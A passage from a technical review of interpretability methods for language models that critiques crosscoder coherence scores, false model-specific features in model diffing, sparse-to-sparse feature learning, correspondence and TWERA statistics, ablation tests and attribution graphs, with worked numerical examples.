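$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

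Here $x$ contains one token's vectors from all $L$ layers, $z_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $M_\ell$ sets the vector from layer $\ell$ to zero.

To compute the score, Demou and colleagues run the crosscoder on a token and record the feature's activation. They then set only one layer's vector to zero in the crosscoder's input and record the activation again. They divide the difference by the original activation and average the result over 10 million held-out tokens. The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. After doing this for every layer, they divide the sum of the averages by the largest average. The language model runs normally because only the crosscoder's input changes.

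For example, a feature in a four-layer crosscoder might have decoder norms of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Its norm coherence is 3.6/1 = 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. If zeroing the four layers changes its activation by 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, its functional coherence is 1.15/0.9, or about 1.3. The feature writes to all four layers with similar strength, but its activation depends mainly on the first.

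Neither score is an exact count of the layers. In an eight-layer crosscoder, a feature has a functional coherence of 2 if it has changes of 0.5 at two layers and none elsewhere, or if it has a change of 0.5 at one layer and about 0.07 at each of the other seven.

### The gap between the two scores

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token on average, and covered the residual stream after each of eight consecutive MLP blocks near the middle of the model. On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's norm coherence averaged above 7 out of 8, but its functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, and that the evenly spread norms make this failure hard to see.

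Low functional coherence is evidence that a feature doesn't combine information from several layers, but not that the content is absent from those layers. If content stays in the residual stream for eight layers, the vectors at all eight contain it. A crosscoder can then detect the content from one vector and use it to reconstruct all of them, which gives high norm coherence and low functional coherence. Features in a cross-layer transcoder read only one layer by design, so their functional coherence would be exactly 1, yet *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many of them write mostly to later layers.

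The high norm coherence also calls for some caution because the crosscoders that Demou and colleagues trained have no penalty on decoder norms, so nothing pushes a norm to zero at a layer where the feature hardly helps. Norms also depend on the length of the activation vectors at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that all layers would count about equally, which makes norm coherence easier to interpret.

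### Layer masking and shared weights

Demou and colleagues blame the low functional coherence on two properties of standard crosscoders. The weights for different layers are independent, and the loss doesn't discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder (a factorized masked crosscoder), changes both.

Layer masking discourages features from relying on a single layer. During training, the program zeroes each layer's vector with probability $p = 0.05$, independently for every token and layer. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight original vectors. A feature that reads only one layer loses its information whenever that layer is masked, while a feature that reads several layers can stay active.

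Shared weights link the layers. A standard encoder has a separate weight for every combination of residual-stream dimension $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$. The main version of the fmxcoder computes each weight from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell),$$

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $A_j$ belongs to the dimension, $B_i$ to the feature and $C_\ell$ to the layer. All features use the same eight layer matrices, so a training step that changes one of these matrices affects every feature. The decoder has the same form, with matrices of its own.

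This is a low-rank factorization, so the small matrices limit the patterns the weights can form. The limit seems loose at the sizes Demou and colleagues mainly use. On Pythia-410M, $B_i$ has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, almost as many as the 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 encoder weights of a standard feature. The sharing may therefore affect how training adjusts the weights more than it limits which weights are possible.

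On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with masking or shared weights alone, and roughly doubled with both. Without masking, shrinking the matrices until the fmxcoder had an eighth of the parameters didn't help, and the average stayed between 1.5 and 2.1. At full size, raising $p$ to 0.1 brought the average to about 4.1.

Demou and colleagues argue that masking needs shared weights because, in a standard crosscoder, masking can only adjust a feature's weights at layers the feature already uses. This can't be quite right. When a feature is active, training adjusts its encoder weights at every unmasked layer, even where they are small. Shared weights could still make the adjustment faster or more consistent. Demou and colleagues trained each variant only once, so it's hard to tell whether masking alone would always fail.

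### Concepts, surface patterns and probing

Demou and colleagues illustrate the score with features from the masked fmxcoder on Gemma 2 2B. The highest-scoring features tend to represent concepts, and the lowest-scoring ones tend to detect types of characters.

| What activates the feature | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| "regret", "despise", "failure", "gruesome" | 7.0 | 6.9 |
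| "Philadelphia", "Pennsylvania", "Maryland", "Florida" | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| "vampire", "werewolf", "supernatural", "superpowers" | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| characters in hexadecimal and colour codes | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| single digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| closing brackets and braces | 1.0 | 5.5 |

These examples are selected extremes, so they don't show how closely the score follows meaning across the dictionary. The low-scoring features may also not be local to one layer. The digit feature has a norm coherence of 5.8, so it probably helps reconstruct most of the eight layers even though the crosscoder reads it from only one.

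For a broader test, Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate every feature using the tokens that activate it most and up to two passages of context. The model gave separate scores, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the tokens share a concept and how strongly they share a surface pattern such as punctuation. The researchers labelled a feature semantic if its concept score was above 0.7 and its surface score below 0.3, and surface if the reverse was true. They left all other features unlabelled.

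They also tested the dictionaries with probing. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the sentiment of a product review, they chose the single feature that best separated the classes. The feature's F1 score is high if it activates on most texts of the right class and on few other texts.

| Model | Semantic features: standard / masked fmxcoder | Surface features: standard / masked fmxcoder | Average F1 (%): SAE / standard / fmxcoder without masking / with masking |
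|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 / 2,045 | 2,948 / 5,934 | 65.7 / 67.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 / 1,324 | 3,184 / 9,074 | 65.0 / 47.4 / 74.3 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 / 1,195 | 8,693 / 8,925 | 64.6 / 47.0 / 78.4 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 / 3,319 | 6,624 / 4,153 | 64.8 / 51.2 / 81.9 / 73.0 |

The masked fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many semantic features as the standard crosscoders. But surface features also became more common in three of the four models and still outnumbered semantic ones in all four.

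The judge's results don't establish that higher functional coherence makes features more semantic, because they compare the standard crosscoder with an fmxcoder that has both changes. The shared weights could account for much of the improvement. The probing results suggest this, since F1 was highest without masking and adding masking lowered it by 5 to 9 points. In further tests on Pythia-410M with $p$ up to 0.1, the drop reached 14 points. Masking made reconstruction only slightly worse, and both versions of the fmxcoder reduced mean squared error by roughly 25% to 50% compared with the standard crosscoder.

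The standard crosscoder may also be a weak baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, its error was twice that of the SAEs. Demou and colleagues trained all crosscoder variants with the same optimizer settings, which may not suit them equally well. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the initial length of the weight vectors was crucial for training crosscoders properly, and recommends tuning it.

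Demou and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from a single training run per variant, one dictionary size, one sparsity rule and eight middle layers. They also acknowledge that they tried only a coarse range of settings for masking and matrix size, and that they offer no way to choose the masking probability in advance. They warn that GPT-4o mini isn't always reliable at separating shared meaning from shared grammar.

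### Weaknesses of functional coherence

The limitations listed in the paper don't include any problems with the formula for functional coherence itself. The objections here come from working through the arithmetic, not from a published experiment.

The score is a ratio, so it does not reflect the size of the changes. A feature whose activation changes by 0.01 when any one of eight layers is missing gets the maximum score of 8, the same as a feature that switches off completely in each case. In a standard crosscoder, a feature's activation is the sum of the layers' contributions and a constant bias, so small changes at every layer mean that the activation hardly depends on the text. If each of the eight layers contributes at most 1% of the activation, the bias supplies at least 92%, and the feature is probably active on nearly all text.

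The score also doesn't distinguish a feature that needs all its layers from one that any single layer can activate. Suppose two features in a four-layer crosscoder both have a threshold of 7. The first receives 2 from each layer, for a total of 8. Removing any one layer leaves 6, which switches the feature off, so all four changes are 1 and the score is 4. The second receives 10 from each layer, so any one layer is enough to activate it. Removing one layer reduces its total from 40 to 30, so all four changes are 0.25 and the score is again 4.

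Layer masking in fmxcoders favours features that survive the loss of a layer, and Demou and colleagues describe its aim as redundancy. The doubled score may therefore come largely from features that several layers can activate separately. Such features would fit content that persists in the residual stream better than content that several layers build jointly.

Zeroing a layer can also change a feature's activation when the layer carries no information about the feature. Suppose the vector at layer 3 adds 5 to a feature's pre-activation on every text, and the feature's bias subtracts 5. Layer 3 gives no information about when the feature should activate, but zeroing its vector can switch the feature off. The standard crosscoder was trained without zeroed layers. With eight layers and $p = 0.05$, an fmxcoder has at least one layer zeroed on about a third of its training tokens, so the comparison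 tests both dictionaries under a condition that only the fmxcoder was trained on.

Tokens on which a feature is inactive can cause an even larger distortion. Suppose a feature is inactive on a token, and zeroing a layer raises the feature's activation to 0.5. The formula divides 0.5 by $10^{-8}$, which gives 50 million. In an average over 10 million tokens, this token alone adds 5 to the layer's $S$, far more than all the ordinary tokens together are likely to add. The published description doesn't exclude such tokens. Averaging only over tokens on which the feature is active would solve the problem.

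### What to report with the score

The simplest addition is to report the change at each layer before taking the ratio, and how often the feature is active. These values would reveal features that barely depend on any layer.

A second test could keep one layer, remove all the others, and measure the share of the feature's originally active tokens on which it stays active. This share shows whether that layer is sufficient. In the example with a threshold of 7, it is zero at every layer for the feature that needs all four layers, and 100% at every layer for the feature that needs only one.

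Repeating the measurement with something other than zeros would also help. In research on ablating model components, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation replaces a vector with its average over many inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says that this removes information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. That would fix the problem with layer 3. Resample ablation inserts the vector from another input. In a crosscoder, this would combine realistic vectors in an unrealistic way, since neighbouring layers of the residual stream normally share most of their content. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to keep the model's loss low. If a feature scores high with zeros but low with averages, the high score probably reflects the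 constant part of the vectors.

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features during a model's training. It compares decoder norms, but it also sets features to zero to estimate their effect on the model's predictions. Studies that follow features across layers could also use this method.

### False model-specific features

Crosscoders can also compare two models, by reading one layer from each model instead of several layers from one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm. Most had similar norms in both models, while between four and five thousand per model had a substantial norm only in that model. The obvious interpretation is that fine-tuning created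 or removed the features in the two smaller groups.

Minder and colleagues show that this interpretation is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and counted a feature as chat-only if its norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. For two models, this means a norm coherence of at most 1.2.

An L1 penalty on decoder norms can produce false chat-only features in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, in which a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, and the penalty pushes the norm of its base-model decoder to zero. The content is still in the base model, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

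In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a feature shared by the chat and base models into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose a concept has an activation of 3 in both models. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty proportional to 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, each with a norm of 1, have the same total penalty, 3 + 3 = 6. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

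To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take the vector that a chat-only feature adds to the chat model's reconstruction and find the scaling factor, $\beta^{\text{base}}$, that makes it best fit the base model's activations. They find $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ the same way for the chat model. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models contain it equally. Fitting the reconstruction and the error separately shows which problem occurred, because shrunken features appear in the base model's error and decoupled features appear in its reconstruction.

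Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only features, of which 2,132 (67%) were false. Across five pairs of models, the share of false features ranged from 49.5% to 98.3%.

BatchTopK should reduce both problems because it limits the number of active features rather than penalizing norms. A shared feature counts once toward that limit, while a decoupled pair counts twice. On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only features, one of which was false. Across the five model pairs, the false share ranged from 0% to 13.4%, but in two pairs the crosscoder found no model-specific features at all, so their 0% is uninformative.

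An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports this result. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with norms most skewed towards the chat model, added their contributions to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the modified activations. The more skewed half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by norm failed to identify the ones that mattered.

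BatchTopK can err in the other direction by missing real differences. Minder and colleagues point out that it favors a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over a specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model in advance. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones.

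Similar errors could affect crosscoders that span layers. An L1 penalty could shrink a feature's norm to zero at layers where its content is weak, or split one persistent feature into several local ones. Either error would lower norm coherence without any change in the language model, so scores from L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders aren't directly comparable. One could adapt the test from Minder and colleagues by fitting a feature's contribution at one layer to the activations at another. However, this would miss content whose direction changes between layers, which Lindsey and colleagues found is common.

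## Coherence as influence of one feature on the next layer's features

Influence measures assess whether a feature in one layer, such as one for contract dates, helps to activate a different feature in the next, such as one for deadlines. Crosscoder scores don't measure this, since they describe the layers in which a single feature appears. The influence measures that take the least compute use only the trained weights. More demanding ones involve removing a feature and recording what happens in the next layer.

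### The correspondence matrix

Computing the fixed weight between an earlier feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and a later feature's encoder direction $e_j$ for every pair of features in two neighbouring dictionaries gives a matrix:

$$M^{(t)} = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}, \qquad M_{ji}^{(t)} = e_j \cdot d_i .$$

Column $i$ of this product contains the weights from feature $i$ to every feature in the next layer. Laptev and colleagues describe the product as a transition operator between the two layers' features. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin call it the feature correspondence matrix in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026). For GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features per layer, the matrix for each pair of layers has about 419 million entries, so they summarise it with statistics.

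Two of the statistics measure how concentrated the columns are. Kaneko and colleagues drop the signs of the weights and divide each one by the column's total:

$$p_{ji} = \frac{|M_{ji}|}{\sum_{j'} |M_{j'i}|}.$$

The Top-5 ratio is the share of a column's total that its five largest entries hold, averaged over all columns. The column-wise effective rank is

$$R_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_{ji} \ln p_{ji}\Big),$$

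also averaged over columns. It gives the number of equally strong targets that would be as spread out as the actual ones. A column with the shares (0.5, 0.5) has an effective rank of exactly 2. A column with the shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has four targets, but its effective rank is only about 1.2 because one target dominates. The Top-5 ratio is 1 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

Neither statistic depends on the strength or sign of the connections, or on whether different features have different targets. A column with two weights of 0.001 scores the same as a column with two weights of 10. If every feature in a layer had its largest weight to the same feature in the next layer, the columns would look perfectly concentrated, even though nothing in the next layer would distinguish one source feature from another.

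The other two statistics require running text through the model. Kaneko and colleagues compute them from pre-activations because TopK sets nearly all the activations to zero. For linear predictability, they fit a linear map from one layer's pre-activations to the next layer's on 100,000 tokens, then measure $R^2$, the share of variance the map explains, on 10,000 new tokens.

$R^2$ depends mostly on the later layer's features rather than the earlier layer's. A dictionary has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so its pre-activations normally preserve everything in the residual-stream vector. The linear map therefore has the same information available whatever the earlier features are, and they affect $R^2$ mainly through the fit's penalty on large coefficients. $R^2$ rises if the later features respond to directions that are easy to predict.

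Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities between tokens. For every pair of tokens $m$ and $n$, let $K_{mn}$ be the dot product of their pre-activation vectors at one layer, after subtracting the average vector, and let $L_{mn}$ be the same at the next layer. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{m,n} K_{mn} L_{mn}}{\sqrt{\sum_{m,n} K_{mn}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{m,n} L_{mn}^2}} .$$

CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens in the same way. The score stays the same if we shuffle one layer's features or rotate its pre-activation vectors so that each feature becomes a mixture of many. A high CKA therefore can't show that any individual feature has a successor.

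| Statistic | Computed from | Blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 ratio | weights | strength and sign, how the weight divides among the top five, whether all columns share the same targets |
| Column-wise effective rank | weights | strength and sign, whether all columns share the same targets |
| $R^2$ | pre-activations on text | most properties of the earlier features, which features are active, cause and effect |
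| CKA | pre-activations on text | which feature corresponds to which, which features are active, cause and effect |

### Sparse-to-sparse feature learning

Ordinary dictionary training doesn't optimize this matrix to be simple, because it doesn't use the next layer's features. Sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S) trains each layer's features to predict the active features of the next layer.

An S2S dictionary encodes the residual stream as it enters a layer and predicts the residual stream as it leaves. In the first of two training phases, Kaneko and colleagues keep 64 active features per token and train each layer's dictionary to predict the next dense vector. The last layer's dictionary instead learns to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities.

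The second phase allows only 32 active features and works backwards through the model. It begins by retraining the last layer's dictionary, still on the next-token probabilities, and then freezes it. The dictionary for the layer before encodes that layer's input and decodes a prediction of the next residual-stream vector. This prediction then passes through the frozen encoder and TopK of the next dictionary. The loss is the squared difference between the resulting activations and those that the real next vector produces. The newly trained dictionary is then frozen and provides the targets for the layer before it.

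Suppose the real vector activates feature 7 at 2.0 and feature 12 at 1.0, while the prediction activates feature 7 at 1.5 and feature 30 at 0.5. The loss is $0.5^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.5$. An error in the predicted vector that affects none of the selected features does not add to the loss. Starting training from the output is meant to make the targets relevant to the model's predictions, and starting from the first layer instead gave weaker results in steering tests on all eight models.

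The eight models are three sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of Pythia, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Kaneko and colleagues trained every method on the same billion tokens with five random seeds, although S2S went through the tokens twice. The seven baselines include an "end-to-end" SAE, which learns features that preserve the model's output, and a dictionary with a single encoder for all layers. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

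| Method | Top-5 ratio | Effective rank | $R^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 51.2 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| SAE | 0.231 | 45.1 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 33.8 | 0.335 | 0.450 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 30.2 | 0.361 | 0.462 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 26.8 | 0.345 | 0.456 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 24.1 | 0.397 | 0.496 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 21.9 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
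| S2S | 0.545 | 13.2 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

S2S had the best score on every statistic in all eight models, and the differences were significant. A control with the same first phase and schedule, but the dense vector as its target throughout, reached a Top-5 ratio of only 0.314 and an $R^2$ of 0.374, so the second pass over the data doesn't explain S2S's advantage.

Some of the gap in the weight statistics may come from applying one formula to different kinds of dictionary. A residual-stream SAE's decoder reconstructs its own layer's vector, so the matrix covers only what the residual stream carries over to the next layer. An S2S decoder predicts the next layer's vector, which includes what attention and the MLP block add.

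The concentration is also surprisingly high for dictionaries 16 times as wide as the residual stream. If all encoder directions had the same length and were spread evenly over the space, each column would sum to at least 16 times the largest possible weight. The Top-5 ratio would then be at most 5/16, or about 0.31, and the effective rank would be at least 16. On GPT-2 Large, S2S has a higher Top-5 ratio and a lower effective rank than these limits allow, so its encoder directions must be unequal in length or bunched together. If a few of them are very long, they will have large weights from almost every source, which would raise the concentration without giving each feature its own successor. Comparing the encoder lengths, or checking how often the same features appear among the five largest entries, would show whether this happens.

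Kaneko and colleagues also followed individual features by taking the largest weight at each step. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, with the largest weight making up 27% to 31% of the column's total at each step. A feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor as the largest weight's share fell from 17% to 7%.

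For 50 features from layer 17, one language model described each feature and its strongest target, and another judged whether the two expressed the same concept. The second model found a match for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. The test favours features that persist unchanged. It would count a link from a contract-date feature to a deadline feature as a failure, although an influence measure should detect such links.

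### The overlap between training and measurement

Kaneko and colleagues warn that their correspondence statistics partly overlap with what S2S training optimises, so a high score mainly confirms that the training worked. In one control, a freely learned map between the two layers' features had an even higher Top-5 ratio of 0.766 but preserved the model's output poorly. They therefore treat steering and ablation as their main independent evidence.

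To steer a model, they take the difference between each feature's average activation on positive and negative examples, and add a multiple of it to the feature's activation at every layer. The same multiple can change the output much more with one dictionary than with another, so they choose it separately for each method to shift the next-token probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.05 nats per token. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure the shift relative to the same dictionary without steering, so differences in reconstruction don't count as steering effects.

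S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every baseline in 12 of them. On GPT-2 Large, it shifted a classifier's probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, compared with 0.178 for the crosscoder.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, S2S reportedly improved accuracy by 0.498 and the end-to-end SAE by 0.432. It is unclear whether these figures are fractions or percentage points. If they are fractions, S2S raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points, which seems implausible for such a small shift in the model's output. If they are percentage points, each improvement amounts to less than one of the 163 test questions.

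For the ablation test, Kaneko and colleagues set the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer to zero and measured how much this increased the KL divergence between the output and the original model's output. The average increase over the eight models was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE. On GPT-2 Large, removing the most active S2S features had 1.52 times the effect of removing other active features matched for magnitude, compared with 1.37 times for the end-to-end SAE.

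Both tests measure effects on the model's output, and steering changes many features at every layer at once. The tests support the claim that S2S features matter to the model, but they don't show whether a feature with a large weight in the correspondence matrix influences its target. Testing that would require removing the feature and measuring the effect on the target.

### Why a large weight need not mean influence

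Every feature in one layer has a weight to almost every feature in the next, because thousands of directions share the residual stream. Many of these weights have no effect on real text. For example, a large weight from a feature for cricket scores to a feature for Python error messages has no effect if the two never occur at the same token. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

Researchers found a lot of interference in the weights of an 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder. For one feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest weights went to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text, so the sample doesn't prove that all of these weights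 are interference.

Statistics about joint activity can filter out interference. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later features and $w_{i \to j}$ is the weight between them, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$\text{TWERA}_{i \to j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\; w_{i \to j},$$

which stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the later feature is strongly active. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together gets a value of 0. A weight of 0.1 gets a value of 2 if the fraction is 20. Sorted this way, the connections of the game feature were much easier to interpret.

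The correction can be too strong. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with tiny weights had large TWERA values, so joint activity affected the ranking more than the weights did. TWERA also misses inhibition. If a feature has a weight of −10 to another and always switches it off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is 0 despite the strong influence.

Two features can be active together and have a large weight between them without one influencing the other, because the matrix leaves out biases and the selection of active features. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also switch off another with no weight between them, by raising a third feature that takes the second one's place among the K active features. Kaneko and colleagues therefore describe the matrix as a summary of potential coupling, not of exact causal contributions.

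### Removing a feature and measuring the next layer

Ablation accounts for biases, feature selection, attention and the MLP block because the model runs with the feature removed. Balcells and colleagues run GPT-2 small on some text and store the feature activations at the next layer and the SAE's error vector at the current one. They then run the same text again, set one current-layer feature to zero, decode the remaining features and add back the stored error vector. The next layer therefore receives the same input minus that feature's contribution, and the change in each next-layer feature is the effect of the ablation. Without the stored error vector, the test would also measure the effects of the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

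Balcells and colleagues used this test to check their correlation measures on a sample of feature pairs. More similar pairs had larger ablation effects on average, but the relationship was weak enough that they recommend treating their graph as mainly correlational. They had to sample because each ablation needs its own run of the model, as removing two features in the same run could mix their effects.

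*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) extends the procedure to every later layer in models of gene activity. It removes a feature in 200 cells and draws a link to any later feature that changes in the same direction in more than 70% of those cells, provided the standardised effect is above 0.5. This effect appears to be the average change divided by how much the changes vary between cells. If so, a tiny but consistent change can pass the threshold, and the number of links is a poor measure of their strength.

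Part of the effect of ablating feature $i$ follows from arithmetic alone, as in the removal test by Laptev and colleagues. Here, that part is a drop of $z_i (d_i \cdot e_j)$ in the pre-activation of feature $j$. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that direct effects in their own interventions are nearly certain to match the prediction when attention is held fixed. The effects further along the chain are the informative ones. For these, the rank correlation (which compares the order of the values) between the influence they predicted for a pair of features and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72 over 20 prompts.

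For residual-stream SAEs, subtracting the direct path's effect would make the test more informative. If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, removing that feature lowers the later feature's pre-activation by 1.5 through the direct path. A measured drop of 2.4 would mean that attention and the MLP block contributed the other 0.9, while a drop of exactly 1.5 would mean that the layer only passed the content on.

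### Where ablation misleads

A feature can influence another and still show no effect when removed. If the "Life" features in GPT-2 small form a true OR gate and both earlier ones are active, removing either one leaves the later feature on, so each looks irrelevant when removed alone. Balcells and colleagues list this as a limitation of removing one feature at a time. Testing every pair isn't practical, since a layer with 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs.

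A feature can have a clear effect on the model's output without the model needing it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using sentences where the model must choose between two people. Removing one of these features lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. But removing 15 of them together reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name in 98.4% of cases.

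The result can also depend on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that activate on only one token of the vocabulary, using six models and three families of SAEs. The model's score for that token fell in 178 of 208 combinations of dictionary and layer. But with SAEs from *Llama Scope*, the token's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of its original position 96% to 98% of the time. They conclude that the *Llama Scope* features are locally redundant, unlike those from *Gemma Scope* or their own BatchTopK dictionaries. They also found that removing features in early layers disrupts the layers that follow, while removing them in late layers changes the output directly. A feature can therefore have little effect on the next layer's features but a large effect on the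 output, especially late in the model.

Later parts of the model may also compensate for the missing feature. Ameisen and colleagues point out that previously inactive components can become active and dampen the effect of removing it. Ablation measures the effect after this compensation, so the result can be smaller than what the feature contributes when nothing is removed.

Removing related features together reduces the problem of redundancy, but removing a larger group does more damage whatever its features represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore compares each group with random groups of the same size that are active about as often and as strongly. On one task that the model had to infer from examples in the prompt, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average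 over 20 draws. The same comparison would work for links between layers if the change in a chosen feature at the next layer were measured instead of accuracy.

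## Attribution graphs and the correctness of answers

A model's answer usually depends on many links between features. An attribution graph combines the links that were active on one prompt, so researchers can trace content from the prompt to the model's next token. Some researchers have also tested whether graphs for wrong answers differ from graphs for correct ones.

### Building a graph for one prompt

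Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. With their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement model on its own had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add a correction equal to the MLP block's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. With the attention weights and normalisation divisors frozen at their recorded values, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt.

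The two models could work differently even though their outputs are identical. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably in subsequent layers.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the most likely next tokens. The weight of an edge is one node's direct contribution to another, including what frozen attention carries over from earlier positions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the part the transcoders miss can't be traced back to other nodes.

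Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by influence. If $c_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$, they compute

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|c_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |c_{s' \to t}|}, \qquad B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

$A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$, and $B_{ts}$ is the total strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$. A node's influence is its total effect on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the formula uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other count as strong influences.

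The pruned graph is a hypothesis that researchers can test by changing features. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the separate paths would suggest.

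### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Let $I_t$ be node $t$'s influence on the output, with the output itself counted as 1, and let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes. Then

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} I_s, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

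where the second formula covers only nodes that have inputs. Every path starts at either an embedding or an error node, so the replacement score is the share of influence that features trace all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step that features explain.

For example, suppose an embedding activates one feature, which activates a second, which raises the output. If 20% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

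Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if the transcoders are equally accurate at every step. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, partly because cross-layer transcoders can skip steps.

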